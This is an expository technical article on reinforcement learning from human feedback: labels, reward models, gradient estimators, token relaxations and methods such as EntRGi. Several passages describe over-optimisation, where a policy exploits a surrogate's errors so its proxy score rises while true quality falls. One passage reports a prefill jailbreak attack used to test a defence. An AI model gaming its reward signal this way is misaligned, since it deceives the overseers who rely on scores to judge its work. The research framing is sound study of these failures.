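# What is lost when human judgment is distilled into a differentiable surrogate for optimization

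## What does it mean to train against a stand-in for human judgment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as summarizing a letter well or answering a question with tact. People compare samples of a system's output. Developers fit a second model to predict which sample a person would choose, then train the system to produce outputs that score well under that model. The second model is a surrogate, a learned or computed score that stands in for human judgment during training. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward, and researchers call the system being trained the policy. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over the texts it might produce in reply to a prompt.

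In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used the method to train models that summarize Reddit posts. One post came from a woman dreading a trip to look at wedding dresses. Her mother had left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law was coming along, and she feared bursting into tears and giving offense. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A covered more of the post, including the bridal party, but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B was accurate but left out everything except the tears and the mother-in-law. Of the seven labelers hired to compare summaries, four chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones to show the trade-off, so it is harder than most.

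To train a model to write summaries that readers value, people judge summaries in limited time and labels record their judgments. A surrogate is then fitted to many labels, and a policy is optimized against the surrogate. Some of what readers value can be lost at every step, in three ways. Judgments can fail to reflect what people value. Surrogates can fail to match the judgments, either because the labels left something out or because the fit is poor. And optimization can exploit the remaining errors by pushing the policy toward outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's problems in nearly the same way, under human feedback, reward model and policy, though it counts the form of the label as part of the human feedback. The distinction matters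 in practice because more patient labelers will not fix a badly fitted surrogate.

### From what a reader values to a recorded label

The OpenAI researchers wanted a summary to convey the post faithfully to someone who would read only the summary. They gave labelers a list of six qualities to look for, with essence and clarity at the top and concision and style at the bottom. They set no hard rules for trading these qualities off, so the instructions don't settle the case of the wedding post.

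A labeler applies such a standard to one pair at a time. Casper and colleagues say labelers commonly make mistakes because they have little time, lose attention, and are paid per item. They also cite an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, so haste is only part of the problem. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2020) describes an earlier project in which summarization models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers rated these summaries very highly, perhaps because they were relying on simple heuristics.

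Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers paid training, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labelers were evidently matching a researcher's first verdict about as well as anyone could. But when the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be deference to a colleague. Even so, considered verdicts seem to differ from first verdicts, and the training data consist of first verdicts.

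The label then leaves out most of what the labeler thought. Labelers in the OpenAI project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the formula for fitting the surrogate uses only which summary won. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this reduction to a binary signal as common and points out that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown; both may be wrong. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes story-comparison annotations that record a final verdict but not why one story beat the other. Most pairs in the OpenAI data also received only one label. If the wedding post had been one of them, the record would show a win for A or, with a different labeler, for B, with no sign that it was a near tie.

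### Why not ask people every time?

Labelers spent thousands of hours making the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. One reinforcement learning run then went through a million episodes, each ending in a new summary that needed a score. That is about fifteen scores for every comparison in the dataset. Lambert estimates that a small six-week contract for preference data costs about $500,000. Speed matters as much as money, since the policy cannot update until the scores come back.

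Expert judgment is even scarcer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. To find out how far direct expert supervision could take the models, they trained on up to about 100,000 samples, graded by a stronger language model in place of a human expert. A small group of human specialists could not grade samples that quickly.

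Sometimes a third reason for using a surrogate is that it is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how its score would change if the output changed slightly. A training method may be able to use that information, which a labeler's verdict doesn't provide.

### Fitting a score to the labels

The standard surrogate is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces the number. To connect numbers with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

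$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss, the quantity to minimize, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose 75% of labels favor A over B, and let $g$ be the gap $r_A - r_B$. The average training loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(g) - 0.25\log\sigma(-g)$. It is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.75$, which gives $g = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. The four-to-three split on the wedding post would give $\ln(4/3)$, about 0.29. With only one label, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. Scores stay finite in practice because the same network must fit tens of thousands of other pairs and developers typically pass through the data only once. The gap for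 any particular pair therefore depends largely on the labels for similar pairs.

The labels determine only the gaps between scores for summaries of the same post. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the 75% case exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons within each post therefore cannot show whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another, or whether either is any good. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding a prompt-dependent amount does not change the best policy in the standard training problem.

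A more harmful limit, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) observes, is that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one answer wins but not how strongly people prefer it. The model therefore assigns a larger reward gap to a trivial improvement that 99 labelers in 100 notice (about 4.6) than to a grave error that one labeler in four overlooks (1.10).

Developers often speak of distilling human judgment into a model. In the technical sense that Lambert describes, distillation trains a student network to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to all possible answers. A reward model gets much less information from people, usually only which of two answers they preferred.

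Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, reported that reward models commonly peaked at 60 to 75% accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Labelers in the OpenAI project agreed with each other only 72% of the time, which may explain much of the shortfall. Systematic errors are more worrying. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that current reward models capture human preferences between stories poorly and often score machine-written stories above human-written ones.

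### Other kinds of surrogate

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, often after written reasoning. It is quick to set up because it needs instructions rather than a large set of comparisons. Trained reward models sometimes match human judgment more closely. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they correlated with human ratings of specificity at 0.53, against 0.38 for a majority vote of LLM judges. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) found that letting the judge reason first brought it closer to human ratings, but left the reasoning out of training because it used too many tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write.

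A preview of Lambert's book from its publisher, Manning, describes AI feedback as less noisy than human feedback but more biased. The lower noise may not make up for the added bias in training, because random errors tend to cancel over many examples, while a steady bias rewards the same mistake every time.

Some newer surrogates are based on expert work instead of ratings. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model learns to write grading rubrics that separate expert human writing from a policy's current output, and the policy then trains against those rubrics. The paper reports large gains in writing quality, but also that the rubrics do not yet fully capture what makes the expert writing good.

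Embeddings offer a simpler kind of score. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text or image, so a computer can measure the similarity of two items by the distance or angle between their vectors. Developers use this similarity as a surrogate for human judgment when they treat closeness to an approved example as a sign of quality. A summary of the wedding post could score highly for resembling a good reference summary even if it said the wrong person cried.

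### Optimizing the policy against the score

The usual pipeline has three phases. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, collect comparisons of its outputs and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. In that last phase Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary $y$ of a post $x$ the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

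where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is its starting point. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from where it began. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it holds the summaries close to the sort on which the reward model was fitted. It is a fairly gentle brake. The OpenAI team set $\beta$ at 0.05, so a summary that training has made a thousand times likelier pays about 0.35, less than a third of the 1.10 gap in the 75% example.

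Rafailov and colleagues show that the exact optimum of this objective is reached by multiplying each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward gap of $\ln 3$ multiplies the odds of A over B by $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. A finite training run may not get that far, but the objective favors turning a three-to-one majority among labels into near certainty in the output.

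The method works up to a point. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate those references. But the method still assumes that a higher score means better behavior. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) identify this assumption in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, and they treat reward models as targets for optimization rather than accurate representations of human values. Researchers test the assumption by comparing the proxy reward, which is the score being optimized, with a gold reward, which is a more trusted score such as fresh human comparisons. Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Ye and Benton reached it within a few hundred training steps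 when a weak model did the grading.

Developers can train a language model against a reward model without differentiating the reward model's score with respect to the text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the standard objective is not differentiable because a language model emits discrete tokens, even though the reward model is itself a differentiable network. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which use the score of a finished output to make high-scoring outputs more likely. PPO would work the same way if a human labeler could supply the same scores fast enough.

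## Which oversight signals can pass a gradient to the model being trained?

Some training methods, unlike PPO, need the slope of the score, which is how fast the score would change if the output changed slightly. These methods can't use a signal without a usable slope, however well it reflects what people value.

All of these methods, including PPO, adjust the policy by following a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the average reward would change with each of the policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The methods estimate the gradient in different ways, so they have different requirements for the signal.

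### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(y)]=\int p_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,dy$$

For text, a sum over possible texts replaces the integral. One estimator differentiates the probabilities. The reward of a given output doesn't depend on $\theta$, so

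$$\nabla_\theta J=\int r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)\,dy$$

This is not yet an average over the policy's outputs, so sampling outputs won't estimate it. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)/p_\theta(y)$, solves the problem by turning $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ into $p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

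This is the score-function gradient, where "score" is the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, not the reward. To use the formula, a developer samples an output, obtains its reward, computes the parameter change that would make that output more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. The REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 does this, and PPO is a refinement of it. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports that several groups derived the estimator in the 1960s.

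The other estimator differentiates through the output itself. It needs a recipe $y=g(\epsilon,\theta)$ that builds the output from the parameters and some random noise $\epsilon$, where the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on $\theta$. The average is then over the noise, and the chain rule does the rest:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[r(g(\epsilon,\theta))\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g(\epsilon,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

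This is the pathwise gradient, which many papers call the reparameterization trick. Its first factor, $\partial r/\partial y$, is the slope of the reward with respect to the output, and the score-function formula has no such factor.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, explain that the score-function estimator still works when the reward jumps or the output is discrete, provided the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters. The pathwise estimator, by contrast, requires the reward to vary continuously as the parameters move the output. It fails on a step function because the slope is zero almost everywhere.

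### A worked example

Suppose the policy outputs a single number $y$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the reward is $-(y-3)^2$, which is highest at $y=3$. The average reward is $-(\theta-3)^2-1$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $-2(\theta-3)$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where the average reward is $-10$ and the slope is 6, so both estimators should average 6.

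For the pathwise estimate, $y=\theta+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope of the reward is $-2(y-3)$ and the slope of $y$ in $\theta$ is 1, so each sample gives $6-2\epsilon$. For the score-function estimate, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=y-\theta=\epsilon$, so each sample gives $-(\epsilon-3)^2\epsilon$. In the last column below, the developer subtracts a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. The baseline here is the mean reward, $-10$.

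| Noise $\epsilon$ | Output $y$ | Reward | Pathwise | Score-function | Score-function with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −25 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | −1 | −16 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 18 |

In the row for $\epsilon=1$, the output is better than average, but the plain score-function estimate is negative and would push $\theta$ away from 3. Because all the rewards are negative, each update makes the sampled output less likely, and the model improves only because bad outputs lose more probability than good ones. Subtracting the mean reward of $-10$ changes this row's reward from $-4$ to $6$, so the estimate pushes $\theta$ toward 3. The subtraction doesn't change the average estimate, because probabilities sum to one, which means $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages zero, as does any constant multiple of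 it.

The pathwise estimate $6-2\epsilon$ has variance 4. The plain score-function estimate expands to $-\epsilon^3+6\epsilon^2-9\epsilon$, whose square averages 258. Subtracting the square of the mean, 36, leaves a variance of 222. With the mean as baseline, the estimate becomes $-\epsilon^3+6\epsilon^2+\epsilon$, and its variance is $118-36=82$. The best constant baseline, $-12$, only lowers the variance to 78. Averaging $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$, so a developer would need about 56 plain score-function samples, or 21 with the mean as baseline, to match a single pathwise sample.

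The gap usually widens as outputs get longer. Schulman and colleagues note that score-function variance often rises linearly with the number of sampled variables, and a long text contains hundreds of sampled tokens. But in tests on simple functions, Mohamed and colleagues found that no estimator was always best, and that the pathwise estimator's variance grew as the function became more sharply peaked.

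Small errors in a surrogate can also reverse the ranking of the two estimators by variance. Suppose a reward model has learned $-(y-3)^2$ with an error of $0.1\cos(100y)$. Its score is off by at most 0.1, but its slope is off by as much as 10. The pathwise variance rises from 4 to 54, while the score-function variance stays at about 222. An error of $0.3\cos(100y)$ would raise the pathwise variance to 454, which reverses the ranking. The usual check on a reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons, tests its scores but not its slopes.

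A person would have great difficulty supplying the fourth number in each row of such a table. A rater can give the output $y=1$ a score of $-4$, which is enough for the score-function estimate, but the pathwise estimate also needs the slope at that point, which is 4. We could ask the rater to score two nearby outputs, say 0.9 and 1.1. Exact ratings of $-4.41$ and $-3.61$ would give the right slope, but a rater who uses whole numbers would answer $-4$ both times, giving a slope of zero. For an output with a thousand dimensions, the rater would have to provide such a pair of ratings for each dimension.

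### Sorting the signals

The table below sorts common oversight signals by whether their slope with respect to the output is available. All seven can drive score-function training.

| Signal | Usable slope? | Reason | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Yes | Every step from input vectors to score is a smooth network operation | Access to the model's weights and, for text, a continuous version of the tokens |
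| LLM judge read from its output probabilities | Yes | The probability of "safe", or of each possible grade, varies smoothly with the input | The same as a reward model |
| LLM judge that samples written reasoning first | In part | Sampling breaks the path from the text, through the reasoning, to the grade | Softened reasoning tokens, or a score-function term for the reasoning |
| Embedding similarity | Yes | Distance and angle are smooth functions of vectors that a network computes | The same as a reward model |
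| Human rater | No | A rating is one number, with no record of how nearby outputs would have fared | A learned model of the rater, or ratings of many near-identical outputs |
| Real-world outcome | No | Nobody can differentiate through events such as a sale or a recovery | A differentiable simulator or a learned predictor of the outcome |
| Tool or test execution | Usually no | A test passes or fails, and small changes to code alter nothing or break it | A smooth version of the tool or a learned predictor of its result |

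The row an LLM judge belongs to depends on how the developer reads its output. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed a differentiable safety score to find which of a model's parameters most affect the safety of its replies. They gave each reply to Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and used the probability it assigned to "safe" as the score. If they had recorded only the verdict, small changes to a reply would almost always have left the score unchanged.

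Numerical grades can be treated the same way. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training LLM judges, averages the digits 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If a judge gives 60% to a grade of 4 and 40% to a grade of 5, its score is 4.4. An edit that shifts the split to 55% and 45% raises the score to 4.45, although the judge's most likely grade is still 4.

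A judge that writes out its reasoning is harder to differentiate. The text under review affects the grade directly, and also affects which reasoning the judge happens to write. Let $v(y,c)$ be the grade that the judge gives to text $y$ after writing reasoning $c$, and let $p_J(c\mid y)$ be the probability of that reasoning. If $y$ is in a continuous form, the slope of the average grade has two parts:

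$$\nabla_y\,\mathbb{E}_{c}[v(y,c)]=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\nabla_y v(y,c)+v(y,c)\,\nabla_y\log p_J(c\mid y)\big]$$

This is an instance of the mixed formula that Schulman and colleagues give. The first term holds the reasoning fixed and differentiates the grade. The second is a score-function term, which adds noise. Zhang and colleagues use the same split when they train the judge's own parameters, using a policy gradient for the reasoning and backpropagation, the standard way of passing gradients backward through a network, for the final grade. A developer who kept only the first term would be assuming that the judge's reasoning doesn't depend on what the judge reads. Judges that reason first can match people better, as *Retell, Reward, Repeat* found with its story ratings, so the surrogate closest to human judgment may be the one with the least usable gradient.

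Tests of computer code are often trustworthy, but their scores almost always change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of cooperating language models on rewards of 1 or 0, using REINFORCE, which doesn't need a differentiable reward. For programming tasks, the reward depended on whether the code passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does). Counting the fraction of tests passed would make the jumps smaller but wouldn't remove them. Some tools that carry out smooth calculations are exceptions, such as a physics simulation written in a language that supports differentiation.

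The cost and delay of human ratings are enough to explain why RLHF replaces people with reward models. Differentiability is a further reason only when developers want pathwise training, which passes the reward's gradient back through the output to the model being trained. This works fairly directly with image models because pixels are continuous numbers. With text, a differentiable reward is not enough, because the model samples discrete tokens and the gradient can't pass directly through that step.

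### Text is discrete

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then samples one token. The probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, but a small change in the parameters either leaves the sampled token the same or replaces it with another. If "nervous" becomes "afraid", there is no intermediate token for the reward model to score.

The pathwise estimator requires writing the draw as a function with separate noise. This is always possible, but *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) points out that it is not always possible to find a differentiable function. The standard method for tokens is the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and chooses the token with the highest total. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly, but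 it is not differentiable because choosing the highest total is a step function.

Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of the highest with a smooth blend. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $g_k$ its noise, the weight of token $k$ in the blend is

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how soft the blend is. Say the candidates are "happy", "nervous" and "afraid", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise comes out as −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The totals are about −0.89, −0.30 and −1.51, so a real draw would pick "nervous". At $\tau=1$ the blend is 30% "happy", 54% "nervous" and 16% "afraid". At $\tau=0.1$ it is 99.7% "nervous", which is nearly a real token. But the slope has almost gone as well: the rate at which the weight on "nervous" responds to its own log-probability falls from 0.25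 to 0.03. A low temperature gives realistic inputs and weak gradients for most draws.

A simpler relaxation leaves out the noise and gives the reward model a soft embedding, which is the average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. In the example, this would be half "happy", three-tenths "nervous" and one-fifth "afraid". Either way, the reward model receives vectors that match no real token, though it was trained only on real tokens. The policy also learns to do well with blends, but must produce actual tokens when people use it.

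Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, measured the second problem in a game between two small neural networks. A sender network received a photograph and composed a message of up to 14 symbols, which a receiver network used to pick the photograph out of 128. When the sender trained with Gumbel-softmax blends and then switched to discrete symbols, success fell by up to 20%. Part of the reason is that a blend can carry much more information than a symbol, so the networks had learned to rely on information that discrete symbols could not carry.

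Havrylov and Titov used straight-through estimation, which passes the real token forward, so the receiver gets exactly what it will get in use, but computes the gradient as if the token had been a soft blend of tokens. This gradient is biased because the slope is evaluated at one point and applied at another. They estimated the angle between it and the true gradient, and after 400 updates the angle was almost always less than 90 degrees. Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE usually took about five times as many updates to converge. REINFORCE did better when messages were a single symbol, perhaps because an unbiased estimate matters more when the noise is low. These were small networks inventing a code from scratch, so the factor of five is no guide to modern language models.

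Developers can also combine backpropagation with reinforcement learning. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for sender-receiver games, includes a hybrid in which the receiver learns by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE. Developers can also use softened tokens without differentiating the reward. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel-softmax to let a language model reason in blended tokens, but trains it with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check.

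Passing a gradient is also harder when the policy and the surrogate tokenize text differently. The policy's probabilities are over its own vocabulary, while the surrogate has embeddings only for the tokens in its own. Qi and colleagues connect the two with a matrix that has a 1 where a policy token and a surrogate token are the same string, and a 0 everywhere else. A string that is one token for the policy but two for the surrogate has no match, so it contributes no gradient. Score-function training avoids this problem because the developer can convert the finished output back to text and retokenize it for the surrogate.

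### Entropy-aware reward guidance

Soft embeddings give undistorted gradients at unfamiliar inputs, while straight-through estimation uses familiar inputs but distorts the gradients. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) proposes EntRGi, a method that mixes the two token by token. It works on diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, in any order. At each step the model has a probability distribution for each blank, and EntRGi adjusts these distributions to raise a reward model's score before the next tokens are fixed.

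For each blank, let $e_{\text{soft}}$ be the soft embedding and $e_{\text{hard}}$ the embedding of a token drawn from the distribution. The reward model receives

$$e=(1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}}+w\,e_{\text{hard}},\qquad w=\frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how undecided the model is. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log K$ when all tokens are equally likely, so $w$ runs from 0 to 1. Slopes flow back as though the whole input had been soft. Where the model is nearly sure of a word, the soft embedding is close to a real token and EntRGi mostly uses it. Where the model is undecided, the soft embedding would be a blur of thousands of words, so EntRGi leans toward the sampled token.

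The formula guarantees less distortion of the slope than straight-through estimation, because $e$ is always at least as close to $e_{\text{soft}}$ as $e_{\text{hard}}$ is, but the reward model may still score the mixture inaccurately. The maximum entropy in the team's experiments is about 11, so a blank with an entropy of 5.5 gets an equal mix of $e_{\text{soft}}$ and $e_{\text{hard}}$, which may be far from any real token. Tejaswi and colleagues assume that the reward model's error grows steadily with this distance, so the case for EntRGi depends on its experimental results.

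They tested it with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, on prompts from three benchmarks. Each method produced four replies per prompt. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the replies are, was 0.7. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the average reward of the best reply, as scored by the reward model used for guidance. The second is a grade from LMUnit, a much larger judge that was not used for guidance.

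| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no gradient | 2.99 / 4.15 | 1.65 / 3.91 | 5.11 / 4.02 |
| Soft embeddings | 3.95 / 4.22 | 2.30 / 3.97 | 5.45 / 4.02 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 / 4.22 | 1.87 / 3.93 | 5.11 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 / 4.25 | 2.44 / 3.98 | 5.70 / 4.04 |

Gradients clearly help raise the reward model's own score. The independent judge's scores improve less, by 0.10 and 0.07 over best-of-four on the first two benchmarks, and the difference on the third is within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favors the gradient methods, since they use extra computation to differentiate the reward model. At this temperature, soft embeddings alone do nearly as well as EntRGi. At a temperature of 0.1, they score well below it (2.19 against 3.07 on Reward-Bench-2), while straight-through estimation comes close at 2.95. EntRGi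 does well at both temperatures, whereas each of the older methods does well at only one.

The team also tried EntRGi on LLaDA, a diffusion model whose vocabulary overlaps only 45% with one reward model's and 55% with another's. EntRGi sets the embedding of every unmatched token to zero. It still beat best-of-four on Reward-Bench-2 by about one point of reward with either reward model, so a gradient that omits about half of the vocabulary can still be useful.

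Guidance alone changes the model's replies but leaves its parameters unchanged. To train the model, the team had it generate replies under guidance and then adjusted its parameters to make those replies more likely. The reward model's gradient therefore shapes the training examples but is never used to update the parameters directly. With Dream, on one set of chat prompts, the final average reward was up to 0.90 points (70%) higher than with a standard reinforcement learning method that used only the scores. With LLaDA, the gain was at most 0.52 points. These comparisons gave each method the same number of training steps. Because each guided step takes longer, the guided method was faster in clock time in only one of four settings.

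More gradient steps do not always improve the output. EntRGi normally takes three steps on the distributions each time it fills in blanks. The reward and the independent grade mostly rose together up to three or four steps, but beyond four the independent grade collapsed. On Reward-Bench-2, the reward kept rising until about the fifth step, a divergence typical of over-optimization.

### Gradients that propose and scores that decide

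Another approach is never to score a blend at all. The surrogate's slope at a real text gives a rough prediction of what would happen to the score if a different token stood in any given place. If $e_v$ is the vector for a candidate token $v$ and $e_y$ the vector for the present token, the predicted score is

$$r(y)+(e_v-e_y)\cdot\nabla r(y)$$

One backward pass through the surrogate yields this prediction for every vocabulary token at every position. For an eight-token phrase and a vocabulary of 10,000, that is 80,000 predictions. They are rough because the formula assumes the score changes linearly, and swapping a word is a large change. But the developer can try the most promising swaps, score the resulting texts in the normal way, and keep only the swaps that raise the score.

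*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, June 2026) applies a related idea while a model is writing. When the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, the method uses the reward model's gradient to pick a token to insert, lets the language model continue from there, repeats this a few times, and keeps the continuation with the highest reward. Lin and Zhang tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to complete. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against the plain model, 34% when the reward model chose the best of 64 replies, and 26% with gradient guidance. It succeeded 38% of the time when the method sampled continuations without the gradient, so much of the improvement comes from the gradient itself. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, the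 success rate fell only from 68% to 59%. Lin and Zhang also describe token-level gradients from large reward models as noisy, and found that always taking the top-ranked token worked better than sampling from the ranking.

That method leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, whereas *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the predictions during training. The policy writes eight tokens to fill a gap in a story, and an LLM judge scores the attempt by the probability it assigns to the completed text. Frost training uses the judge's gradient to select candidate single-token changes, then has the judge score them exactly. Any change that improves on the original attempt replaces it before an ordinary policy-gradient update. Each candidate must already have some minimum probability under the policy, which excludes changes that score well only according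 to the judge's gradient. With the same number of scoring passes, the resulting policy produced better best-of-eight attempts than plain reinforcement learning and kept more variety, though its average reward was no higher. Because the reward is a language model's likelihood estimate, not a model of anyone's preferences, the experiment doesn't show how well a preference model's gradients would work.

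## Is what a model leaves out of one person's judgment knowledge or noise?

A surrogate's score and gradient both depend on what it learned from its labels. Suppose one judge supplies all the labels, so that disagreement between people plays no part. The fitted model will still differ from the judge, partly because it may leave out knowledge, such as a good reason, not recorded in any label, for rejecting a text. It may also leave out noise, such as a careless verdict at the end of a long day. The model can be better than its judge if it leaves out noise, though leaving out knowledge makes it worse. By the 1960s psychologists were comparing experts with statistical models of those same experts, and the models often did better.

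### Strength of preference

A judge can often say how much better one answer is than another, but the usual training formula uses only which one won. This omission matters when a decision involves risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action that yields zero and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 10 or gaining some amount. The gamble is worth taking only if the gain is more than 10. A judge who never makes a mistake when comparing the outcomes will rank the gain first, zero second and the loss last whether the gain is 9 or 11, so no number of these labels can show whether to take the gamble.

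A judge's mistakes make binary labels more informative if they become less frequent as the gap between two options grows, because the error rate then indicates the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model relies on this when it converts a 75% majority into a gap of 1.10 in log-odds. Each binary label records only which option the judge chose, so inconsistency that looks like noise is the only evidence in the labels of how strong a preference is.

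It isn't a reliable trace. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a more general model of choice called Boltzmann rationality. For two options with values $u_A$ and $u_B$ it gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta(u_A-u_B)\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (It is unrelated to the KL penalty that shares its symbol.) The labels determine only the product $\beta(u_A-u_B)$. A 75% majority fits a careful judge with $\beta=1$ and a value gap of 1.10, and it fits a distracted judge with $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 11 equally well. If $\beta$ were the same for every comparison, only the unit of measurement would be in doubt. But $\beta$ is higher for obvious flaws than for subtle ones, which is why the Bradley–Terry model can overrate trivial differences.

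### Ties and refusals to compare

When an interface has no option for a tie, an indifferent judge has to pick at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment methods flawed from the start because their data come from forced choices, with no way to answer that two options are incomparable. If the interface does allow ties, developers can count each one as half a vote for each option, as Knox and colleagues did, which pulls the two scores together. This is right for equally good options, but not for options a person can't rank.

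Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better. We can test whether the person considers them equally good by improving one slightly, say by adding a small yearly payment for moving. If the options had been equally good, the payment would make moving better. Someone who still can't choose has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, where neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. No set of scores can represent this. If moving and staying have the same score, and the payment raises the score for moving, then moving with the payment must score higher than staying.

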